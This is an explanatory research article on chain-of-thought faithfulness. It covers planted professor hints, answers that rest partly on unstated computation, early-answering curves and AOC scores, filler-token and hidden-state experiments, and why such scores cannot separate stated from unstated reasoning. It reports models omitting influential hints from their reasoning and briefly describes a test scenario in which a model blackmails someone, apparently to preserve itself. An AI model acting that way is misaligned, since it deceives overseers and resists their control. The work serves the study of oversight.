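# Partial reliance on stated reasoning alongside unverbalized shortcuts in language models

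## What does it mean for an answer to rest only partly on the written reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. This tends to improve answers on hard problems, and anyone who wants to know why a model answered as it did can read the steps. Doing so assumes that the answer came from those steps, but sometimes only part of it did. In these cases, called mixed reliance, the model drew partly on the written steps and partly on computation that it never put into words.

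In an invented example, a model gets a multiple-choice question: Which of these would slow the melting of an ice cube on a kitchen table: (A) setting it on a metal tray, (B) pointing a fan at it, (C) wrapping it in a wool scarf, or (D) sprinkling salt on it? A line above the question reads, "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." The model writes that wool traps air, which conducts heat poorly and so slows the flow of heat from the room into the ice. It answers C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning.

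Researchers deliberately add lines like this one to questions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put the same sentence, with varying letters, before questions from three standard question sets. In the ice example, everything the model wrote is true and C is the right answer. But people usually think of wool as making things warm, so a model trained on human writing might well have been less likely to choose C without the line about the professor. If the model would not have chosen C without that line, its written reasoning is correct but omits part of why it chose C.

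### How the model gets from the question to the answer

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes how the model outputs one token, takes in the whole sequence again with that token at the end, and computes the next. The model produces both the chain of thought and the answer, such as the letter C, in this same loop. No separate component reads the finished reasoning and draws the conclusion.

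In each round, the sequence passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. These numbers are collectively called activations. Positions exchange information through attention. In the standard account, given in *Beyond Speedup* (2026), each layer stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every past token. The hidden state at a new token depends on a query from that token and on all the stored keys and values. Roughly, the keys determine how much weight an earlier position gets, and the values are the information it passes on.

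When the model is about to produce the letter C, it can still attend to the prompt, including the line about the professor, as well as to the words about wool and trapped air. The activations at the positions of those words can contain more information than the words themselves. By the time the model stores keys and values for "wool" in a middle layer, the hidden state there has already taken in information from the professor line, so that position can carry information about the professor that a reader couldn't find in the word "wool".

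The architecture limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, so a result formed in a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified this by counting the longest series of dependent simple operations that fits between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the longest series was at most 4,490 operations in the smallest and 11,662 in the largest. These are upper bounds, and the useful reasoning a model does within them may be much shorter. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An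 Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a related measure and found that across openly released models it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

The ice question almost certainly needs far less than that. A model could answer it without writing anything, so a chain of thought is no evidence that the answer required one. Even for hard tasks, Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, so other relevant reasoning may be missing from it.

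### The text route and the bypass route

The text route is influence on the answer that passes through the words of the chain of thought, even if those words don't disclose where the influence came from. The bypass route is the prompt's influence on the answer that doesn't pass through those words. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) makes the same distinction, with one path from prompt to chain of thought to answer and another directly from prompt to answer.

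If we copy the paragraph about wool word for word into a new prompt that has the question but doesn't mention the professor, we keep any extra push toward C that the professor gave by changing the paragraph, because that push is in the words. We lose any trace of the professor in the activations at "wool", because the model computes those activations again from the new prompt. Such a trace therefore belongs to the bypass route, even though it was found at the positions of reasoning words.

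The bypass route is legitimate in itself. The paragraph in the example never mentions a letter, so to answer C the model has to look back at the list of options and find the scarf. Here the prompt influences the answer without going through the reasoning. The bypass route becomes a problem when it carries something a reader would have wanted to know about.

Hidden computation is a broader notion that covers processing in the activations whose content the model does not write down. It occurs along both routes, because choosing the word "wool" itself took a great deal of it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the intermediate text has no meaning. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and placed a row of dots between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. They then transplanted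 the keys and values stored at the dots from one problem into another, over 409 matched pairs. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, but it became the answer to the problem that had supplied the dots in only about 6%. The keys and values at the dots evidently held something the answer depended on.

It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary reasoning. When the same model wrote out its steps, Brauer and colleagues found each intermediate value in the activations just before the model wrote it down, so the hidden and written calculations matched much more closely. Extra tokens can also help without performing a hidden calculation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found that meaningless tokens improved one model's multiplication even when the researchers blocked those tokens' positions from drawing on the question,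 so the improvement could not have come from calculating with the particular numbers at those positions.

An unverbalized shortcut is a cue, memory or heuristic that helps determine the answer but isn't mentioned in the chain of thought. The professor line is one if it affected the answer. A half-remembered quiz answer about wool and ice would be another, even if the prompt had no planted line. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where the reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its conclusion, on realistic prompts with no artificial cue.

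The post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a plainer hypothesis than concealment for why a model would leave out the professor's opinion. Sentences in a chain of thought usually record an intermediate result, such as the fact that 66666 in hexadecimal is 419,430 in decimal, bring up a stored fact so that early layers can use it, or check an earlier step. Repeating the professor's opinion does little of this in a short problem, where the model can still easily access the original line. Training that rewards correct answers then gives the model no particular reason to write it down.

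### Dependence, disclosure and soundness

People who ask whether a chain of thought is genuine may be asking whether the answer depends on the text, whether the text states what influenced the answer, or whether the stated logic is sound.

The written reasoning in the ice example is logically sound, but it does not mention the professor. To find out whether the answer depends on that reasoning, one would have to change the text and see what the model then answers, because reading it cannot settle the question.

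The three can also be present or absent in other combinations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives an illustration in which a model compares the product of the two smallest primes with their sum. It writes that the product is 6 and that 2 + 3 = 23, then concludes "6 > 5, so yes." The written sum is wrong but the next line uses the correct value, so the 5 must have come from somewhere else. A chain of thought that ran "I know little about wool, but the professor picked C, so C" would fail in a different way, because it would fully disclose the influence but contain almost no physics.

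The AI company Anthropic compares the undisclosed case to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam. The student may then write a flawless derivation without mentioning the note, and a marker who checks only the derivation will find nothing wrong. Models seem to have the same difficulty when they check reasoning. The nudged-reasoning post describes a few informal tests in which other models were asked to find the flaw in reasoning that a planted hint had steered to a wrong answer. Weaker models consistently saw no problem. Stronger models still often agreed with the flawed logic, even though they could easily answer the question by themselves.

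Jia and colleagues define part of this mathematically. They call a chain of thought *sufficient* if H(answer | text) is low, meaning that knowing the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is *complete* if I(prompt; answer | text) is near zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the text gives. It is *necessary* if changing the text changes the answer. The three properties are logically independent. Necessity is another name for dependence. Completeness resembles disclosure, but a text can be complete without disclosing what influenced it. Suppose the professor line led the model to write a one-sided paragraph about wool, and that paragraph alone settles the answer. The text is then complete, because the prompt adds no further information about the answer, even though the text never mentions the professor.

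The usual term in this literature is faithfulness, and the usual definition goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that persuades the judge but does not reflect how the model arrived at the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably worse than an explanation nobody believes.

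Under this definition, a faithful explanation can describe unsound reasoning, and even a correct proof is unfaithful if the model did not use it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge a weakness in the definition, which is that it requires a comparison with the model's "reasoning process" when the field had no agreed account of what that is or how to compare two of them. They also expected every explanation to lose something, since it approximates a more complicated process, and they called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* similarly observes that people's explanations of their own decisions routinely leave out factors that mattered.

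### The forms that mixed reliance takes

In the simplest form of partial reliance, the two effects add together. In an invented example, the model picks C 30% of the time with neither the professor line nor the wool paragraph, 50% with either one alone, and 70% with both. It makes sense here to say that each contributes 20 points.

Now suppose the model stays at 30% with either the professor or the paragraph alone and reaches 70% only with both. A model might behave this way if it deferred to experts only when the reasoning had already given it some grounds to. Removing either one lowers the figure by 40 points, so the two losses add up to twice the gain, and there is no fact about how much of the gain belongs to each. The architecture permits this because attention combines both sources in one computation, but it is more a possibility than a documented finding. Zaman and Srivastava, for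 instance, estimate direct and indirect effects by changing the prompt or the reasoning one at a time, which would not reveal it.

The shortcut can also shape what the model writes, which then affects the answer. At each sentence the model might recall that wool is warm or that wool insulates. The professor line makes the second a little more likely, and similar shifts in later sentences produce a paragraph from which C follows naturally. The hint then influences the answer through the text, even though the text never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in *Thought Branches*. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint toward a wrong answer raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each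 successive sentence, pasted each partial chain into a prompt with no hint, and let the model finish 100 times. The more of the hinted reasoning they included, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering its reasoning, appeared 30% less often across the hinted reasoning. Macar and colleagues selected both the questions and the chains and used one fairly small model, so the experiment shows that this happens but gives little idea of how often.

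An answer can rest partly on the written reasoning even when no hint has been planted. According to the nudged-reasoning post, when models judge job applications, the candidate's apparent ethnicity and gender affect how often the model writes that the person is too senior for the role, and that statement then affects the verdict.

Reliance on the written reasoning varies between tasks. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about two Anthropic papers, reports that models sometimes rely heavily on their chain of thought and sometimes mostly ignore it. Reliance can also vary between steps, so that the answer depends on some sentences and hardly at all on others. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which a model may blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. They regenerated the reasoning repeatedly until a given idea had disappeared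 entirely, then measured how far the distribution of final actions had shifted. Removing declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would probably take as the motive, shifted it by almost nothing, while removing sentences in which the model formed its plan shifted it more.

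## What do early-answering curves and similar scores measure?

Macar and colleagues tested whether an idea mattered by regenerating the reasoning until that idea had disappeared, which takes many samples. A test that needs fewer samples is to cut the reasoning short, make the model answer immediately, and see whether it gives the same answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues turned this test into a procedure in their 2023 paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and researchers still use and adapt it.

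### From truncated reasoning to a single number

Their main model had 175 billion parameters and was fine-tuned with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. For each multiple-choice question, it wrote 100 chains of thought, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. The chains averaged four sentences. The researchers then added a fixed prompt for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability that the model gave each option letter as its next token.

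They then cut each chain after every sentence, so a four-sentence chain yields five versions, from no reasoning to the complete text. They put each version into the prompt in place of the original chain, followed by the same request for an answer. They left the question whole, so the model could still use everything in it. They then counted how often the answer from each version matched the answer from the complete chain. The early-answering curve plots this match rate against the share of the chain that the model received.

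If the curve is flat and close to 100%, the model would have given the same answer with little or none of its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model produced it after the conclusion was settled. If the curve starts low and climbs late, the later sentences are changing the answer.

The area over the curve, or AOC, reduces all this to one number. Suppose the match rates for some four-sentence chains are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 at the five cuts. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

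0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70

Each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring match rates, and 0.25 is the distance between cuts. The AOC is the remaining area, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each chain length and then averaged them, weighting each length by how common it was.

The AOC cannot reach 1, because the last point on the curve compares the complete chain with itself and is always 1.0. Some matches also happen by chance. On a question with five options, a model that had to guess without its reasoning would still match about one time in five. If its match rate stayed at 0.2 until the final sentence of a four-sentence chain, its AOC would be 0.70. AOCs from tasks with different numbers of options or different chain lengths are therefore not strictly comparable.

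### What the 2023 experiment found

The eight tasks ranged from primary-school science to algebra word problems. The table gives the AOC from truncation, the AOC from a companion test that adds mistakes, and the change in accuracy when the model reasoned before answering.

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
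| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Including the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks where it had the least effect, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

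Lanham and colleagues found it surprising that AOC had little correlation with the accuracy gained from reasoning. The correlation depends heavily on one task, AQuA, which has the highest value on both measures. It is about 0.7 across all eight rows, but about −0.1 without AQuA. The two measures can differ because AOC compares the model's answers with its own final answer, whether or not that answer is right. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the model's answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so nearly as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

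On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could already answer many of these questions without writing out any reasoning. All these figures come from 2023 models and tasks, so they are poor guides to how much a current model relies on its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues described a "defense-in-depth" approach, in which each test is meant to rule out one way that reasoning could be unfaithful, but no test certifies that it is faithful. They wrote that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful for reasons other than being post-hoc. They had no independent way to know how the model reached its answers. Different mixtures of stated and unstated reasoning can also produce the same curve.

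Later versions of the test mostly change what happens at each cut. Matching answers is a crude measure, because a model might go from 55% to 95% confidence in C without its answer ever changing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses probabilities. If p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k tokens of a T-token chain, and p_T is the probability after the whole chain, the score is

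CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer and anything else. A CIR of zero shows only that shortening this particular chain made no difference. A chain that argued for something else might still have changed the answer, so the paper goes too far when it interprets a zero as meaning that the answer depends only on the question.

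In *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also tracked the model's confidence as it reasoned. They found that the reasoning appeared unnecessary in a significant number of cases, more often when the task needed few steps.

### Mistakes, paraphrases and rows of dots

In the added-mistakes test, Lanham and colleagues altered the model's reasoning instead of truncating it. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, the original model continued from there, and the researchers checked whether the final answer changed. In one algebra problem, 24% of the people who own a television own at least four. The altered sentence said 20%, so the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The ranking of tasks was almost the same as with truncation. However, an unchanged answer is ambiguous in this test, because the model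 may have ignored the altered sentence or noticed the error and corrected it.

The paraphrase test checks whether a model stores useful information in its punctuation or word choice, where a human reader would miss it. A model reworded the opening sentences of a chain without seeing the question, and the original model then continued from the reworded text. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not come from its exact phrasing.

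Lanham and colleagues used a filler-token test to check whether reasoning helps merely by giving the model more positions at which to compute. They replaced the whole chain with a row of dots, trying lengths up to that of the longest chain for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. They concluded that the model was not using the extra computation for helpful but unstated reasoning. However, dots are unusual text, and a model that gains nothing from them could still do unstated reasoning at the positions of real words.

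Some newer models do benefit from filler. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reported that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics rose from 45% to 51% when filler came before an immediate answer. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B showed no clear gain on either. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write its own filler, which it did in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, counting raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

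The gains seem confined to certain kinds of problems. *Think Fast* (2026) pooled results across a range of benchmarks and found almost no effect from filler of any length. Most of the tasks in the 2023 experiment test science, general knowledge or reading, so a current model might show no gain on them either.

### Deleting or corrupting one step at a time

Each point on an early-answering curve comes from removing all the reasoning after a cut, so the curve can't isolate the effect of one sentence in the middle. Several recent scores are instead computed by deleting or altering a single step and leaving the rest in place.

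Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models. They define *necessity* as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* as the share that recover the answer when presented alone. Their combined score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If two of six sentences each change the answer when removed, and one of the six recovers it alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

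When judging whether film reviews were positive, GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 14.8%. On school mathematics, GPT-5.4 had 8.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 had 4.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, had a necessity of about 88% on both tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write "decorative" reasoning and that training on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

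There are good reasons to doubt those numbers. For o4-mini, a single sentence recovered the film-review verdict only 1.6% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the review. Random guessing between positive and negative would do far better, so many of the replies were probably empty or in a form the scoring program could not read. The program did have trouble on a news-classification task, where it first gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%. That figure fell to 3.5% once the researchers corrected how the program extracted the answer.

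Low scores are also hard to interpret, because reasoning is repetitive. If a model has two independent routes to the answer, necessity can fall to zero, because whenever removing a sentence breaks one route, the other still works. Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy can't explain a necessity of 0.1%. They reason that k independent routes limit necessity to at most 1/k, so 0.1% would require an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But that bound actually implies 1,000 routes or fewer, which is consistent with there being only two.

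Other experiments suggest that redundancy of this kind is common. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on single steps gave mostly uninformative results, and the paper attributes this to models recovering the answer from the remaining steps. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) took 1,733 chains and replaced one step in each with text of the same length from a different problem. Replacing steps that an earlier test had marked as unnecessary lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step instead lowered it by only 2 points.

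Another difficulty with corrupting steps is that the chain often states the answer outright. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, took worked solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the final third of each. The accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, dropped by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the closing line that gave the answer and corrupted the final third again, accuracy dropped by just 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the late steps came from that line.

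In a related test, Garcia attached a wrong final answer to correct reasoning. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, but one with 32 billion did so about 1% of the time. The work is a single-author preprint, and the models were reading solutions supplied with the dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models reading their own reasoning. Part of the late rise in early-answering curves may still come from the model copying an answer it has just read, since Lanham and colleagues mention that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps.

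Garcia recommends checking how well the model answers from the question alone, noting where the chain states the answer, and corrupting every position before drawing conclusions about any of them. The choice of questions also affects what the scores measure. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores corrupted steps only in chains that ended in a correct answer. This separates dependence on the reasoning from inability to do the task, but excludes every case where a shortcut led the model to a wrong answer.

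Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object to deletion and corruption because both change the information in the chain, so a large effect might mean only that the model reacted to missing or false information. They propose shuffling the steps instead. Their score is the average log-probability per token of the original answer with the steps in order, minus the mean of that value over several shuffled versions.

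The score also served as a training reward for a small model, Gemma-3-4B, alongside a reward for correct answers. When a planted hint changed the trained model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative reward. Rewarding the early-answering score instead lowered accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles to 34.2%, from 41.8% with the correct-answer reward alone.

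Shuffling has limitations too. It can move the line that states the answer away from the end, which brings back Garcia's problem. It also misses reliance on reasoning whose order doesn't matter, so a chain that lists four independent reasons for wrapping ice in wool would score close to zero even if the model had needed all four.

### Forcing an answer from a reasoning model

Truncation is harder with current reasoning models. They write their reasoning in a separate block, often thousands of tokens long, which closes with an end-of-thinking marker before the visible answer. To force an early answer, researchers usually copy the reasoning up to the cut, insert the marker, and let the model continue. To test the model with no reasoning, they can supply an empty block, as Brauer and colleagues did with Kimi K2.5.

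Both methods require the experimenter to write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Some providers don't allow this. Baherwani and colleagues report that prefilling is unavailable for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Basu and Chakraborty got around the restriction by pasting the remaining sentences into a new prompt and asking the question again. But a reasoning model can then generate new reasoning before it replies, which the experimenter can't control.

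Even with prefilling, the end-of-thinking marker may not stop a model's reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, a study of how to save computing time by ending reasoning early, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the marker partway through the reasoning of four openly available models. Some continued reasoning in the answer section, then wrote a second marker before giving their final answer. Averaged over five benchmarks, QwQ-32B did this in 23% to 34% of cases, depending on how the researchers chose the stopping point. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did it in 16% to 28%, and the other two models did it in less than 3%.

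The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. It contained nearly all the uses of "Wait" and tended to be longer when the cut had removed more reasoning (a correlation of 0.67). It also seems to have helped the model answer correctly. When Koh and colleagues increased the distilled model's attention to the inserted marker, the model mostly stopped reasoning past it, but accuracy on the affected problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on one mathematics benchmark and from 84.1% to 68.2% on another.

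In early-answering curves, this problem is worst at the left-hand end, where almost none of the reasoning is kept. In the distilled model on one benchmark, second markers were rare when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of cases when it removed more than nine tenths. The answers meant to show what the model can do with almost no reasoning are therefore the most likely to include new reasoning. If that new reasoning leads back to the original answer, the match rate rises and the AOC falls, so the model appears to depend on its written reasoning less than it does. Koh and colleagues did not calculate such curves, so the size of this error is unknown.

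The 2023 procedure largely avoids the problem because it reads the probabilities of the option letters before the model can write anything. This works less well when the answer is a long number or a paragraph. On the distilled model, Koh and colleagues cut the rate of second markers from 16.3% to 0.1% by adding a phrase that leads into the answer just before the marker, and to 4.4% by inserting the marker twice. Neither remedy lowered accuracy. Forbidding the model to write a second marker did not stop it from reasoning, since its answers became longer and less accurate.

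Counting second markers can also miss extra reasoning. When Koh and colleagues had Qwen3-14B skip its reasoning block, it never wrote a second marker, but its answers averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 when it had reasoned first. Much of the missing reasoning had probably moved into the answer. Anyone who forces answers from a reasoning model should therefore limit what it can write after the cut, or at least report the answers' length.

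## Why can different mixes of stated and unstated reasoning give the same curve?

An early-answering curve gives one number for each point where the reasoning is cut off, such as the match rate or the probability of the final answer. That number depends on at least two things: how much the words written so far support the answer, and how much support comes from computation those words don't state. Both amounts can't be worked out from a single number, so many different mixtures fit any given curve.

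### Two explanations of one set of measurements

Probabilities are awkward to add up because they can't exceed 1, so it is easier to work in log-odds. If an answer has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of zero mean 50%, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Let L(k) be the log-odds of the model's final answer when a researcher keeps the first k sentences of the reasoning and cuts off the rest. Then write

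L(k) = h(k) + t(k)

where t(k) is the support from the words in those k sentences and h(k) is all the unstated support, including whatever the model takes straight from the question. With no sentences there are no words, so t(0) = 0.

Adding the two together is a simplification. A model might use a stated reason only when hidden computation already favoured the same answer, and the equation would then need a third term. Leaving that term out makes the problem easier, but it still has no unique solution.

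Suppose a model writes four sentences about the ice cube and chooses the wool scarf. The researcher measures L at the five cuts and gets −1, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3. Stories X and Y in this table both produce those values.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed L | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of the final answer | 27% | 38% | 62% | 88% | 95% |
| Story X: unstated, h | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
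| Story X: stated, t | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Story Y: unstated, h | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Story Y: stated, t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In story X, the unstated support never changes. The model is initially inclined against the scarf, and only the sentences about trapped air change its answer. In story Y, the sentences help, but the model also retrieves a half-remembered quiz answer as it writes and never mentions it. By the end, each source contributes 1.5, so the sentences provide half of the final support. The two curves are the same at every cut, so any score calculated from them, including the AOC, is also the same.

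In story Y, the text supplies 1.5 of the final log-odds of 3, which is half. But it supplies only 37.5% of the rise in L, because L rose by 4 and the unstated support accounts for 2.5 of that. Even a researcher who knew h and t exactly would have to say which total the share refers to.

X and Y are two of infinitely many solutions. Starting from either one, we can pick any number for each cut after the first, add it to h and subtract it from t, and get another solution. The researcher has five measurements but nine unknowns, namely five values of h and four of t. Cutting the chain more finely widens the gap, since each new cut adds one measurement and two unknowns. Sampling more answers at each cut gives a more precise L but doesn't determine how to divide it between h and t.

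Separating h from t also wouldn't show whether the text is a full account, because t includes any influence the professor line had by shaping the paragraph.

### Cutting words also cuts hidden computation

h may change as the reasoning is cut, even though the question remains in the prompt, because the model also computes at the position of each word in the reasoning. Truncating the reasoning removes words along with the keys and values that the model would have stored at their positions. No position can attend to later ones, so the activations at the remaining positions stay the same. The curve therefore shows only the combined effect of losing the words and the computation at their positions.

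Experiments with filler show that token positions can matter apart from the words that occupy them. Brauer and colleagues measured where DeepSeek V3 directs its attention as it produces an answer. Without filler, up to 15.8% of attention went to the question. With dots between the question and the answer, that share fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13% when there were ten of them and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots' positions in turn drew on the question, so they relayed information from it to the answer. If the positions of ordinary words do something similar, shortening the reasoning removes some of the positions that relay information.

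More direct evidence comes from real words. In *MEMENTO* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B to divide its reasoning into blocks and write a short summary of each. Once the model had summarized a block, it could no longer attend to it. Normally, the keys and values at a summary's positions are computed while the model can still attend to the block. When the researchers kept the words of each summary but recomputed its keys and values without the block, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

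The researchers also planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small network to read it from the keys and values at the summary. The network got 60–70% of the digits right, against 10% by chance, although the summary's text was unrelated to the passcode. Activations can therefore carry far more information than the words at their positions. But these models had learned to depend on their summaries, and the extra information came from earlier written reasoning that the researchers had hidden, so the result doesn't show how much unstated reasoning activations carry in an ordinary chain of thought.

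Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the hidden state at one word of a chain of thought and inserted it into a run where the prompt told the model to give only an answer. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of school mathematics problems when answering directly, but for 99.5% of the problems, at least one inserted state led it to the right answer. Those problems included all but six of the roughly 200 on which its written reasoning had gone wrong.

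That figure counts the best of a very large number of attempts on each problem, so it is less impressive than it looks. States from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, while states from the numbers in a calculation worked only 13.2% of the time. The states from verbs also tended to make the model write out its steps, despite the instruction not to, so some of them may have prompted new reasoning without containing a solution themselves.

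In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a follow-up on 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found that on average 17% of the reasoning states they inserted led LLaMA 3.1 8B to the right answer, as did 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When the models answered directly with nothing inserted, their accuracy was 46% and 52%, so inserting a state lowered accuracy on average. Together, these experiments make it plausible that h rises as the model writes, as in story Y, but none measured such a rise.

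### Thresholds can hide or exaggerate a contribution

Many curves lose even more information because they record only whether the answer matches. Suppose the ice question had two options, so that the model picks C whenever L is above zero. If the unstated support is 1 at every cut and the complete paragraph adds 2, L starts at 1 and ends at 3. The model picks C at every cut, so the match rate stays at 100% and the AOC is zero. This would usually be interpreted as post-hoc reasoning, but the stated reasoning provided two thirds of the final support and raised the probability of C from 73% to 95%.

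A threshold can also make a partial contribution look like a complete one. Suppose the model starts with a strong leaning against C, with L at −2, and the text and the unstated computation each add 1.5. Together they raise L to 1, so the model picks C. Without the text, L is −0.5 and the model switches to the other option. The same would happen if someone could remove the unstated computation and leave the text. A researcher who tested only one of the two would attribute the whole effect to it.

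This resembles the earlier example in which the professor line and the wool paragraph raised the probability of C only when both were present. The two interacted in that example, but here their effects add up, and the cutoff at zero makes them look as though they interact. So an answer that changes whenever either source is missing doesn't show that the two sources interact.

With slightly different numbers, both sources appear to have no effect. If L starts at −1 and each source adds 2, L ends at 3, and removing either source leaves L at 1. The answer stays the same in both tests, but removing both sources would change it.

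### Recording probabilities instead of answers

Using probabilities does solve the threshold problem. *LIFT* (2025) defines a truncation score for step i of an n-step chain as

log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_n) − log p(a | q, r_1, …, r_(i−1))

where q is the question, a is the answer and r_1 to r_n are the steps. The score is the amount by which the log-probability of the answer falls when step i and everything after it are missing. In the example with an AOC of zero, removing the whole paragraph takes the probability from 95% down to 73%, which gives a score of 0.26. The contribution that the match rate concealed now shows up.

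For stories X and Y, though, the probabilities are identical at every cut, so any score computed from those probabilities is the same for both. Removing the whole chain, for example, gives a score of 1.26 in each.

Probabilities also saturate, because further support can hardly raise the probability when a model is already nearly certain. Suppose the text always adds 2 to the log-odds. The *LIFT* score is 1.43 if the log-odds rise from −2 to 0, 0.26 if they rise from 1 to 3, and only 0.016 if they rise from 4 to 6. The last score is about 90 times smaller than the first, even though the text contributes the same amount. Reporting log-odds directly avoids this in principle, but the log-odds of a nearly certain answer depend on the tiny probabilities of the alternatives, which are hard to estimate by sampling answers.

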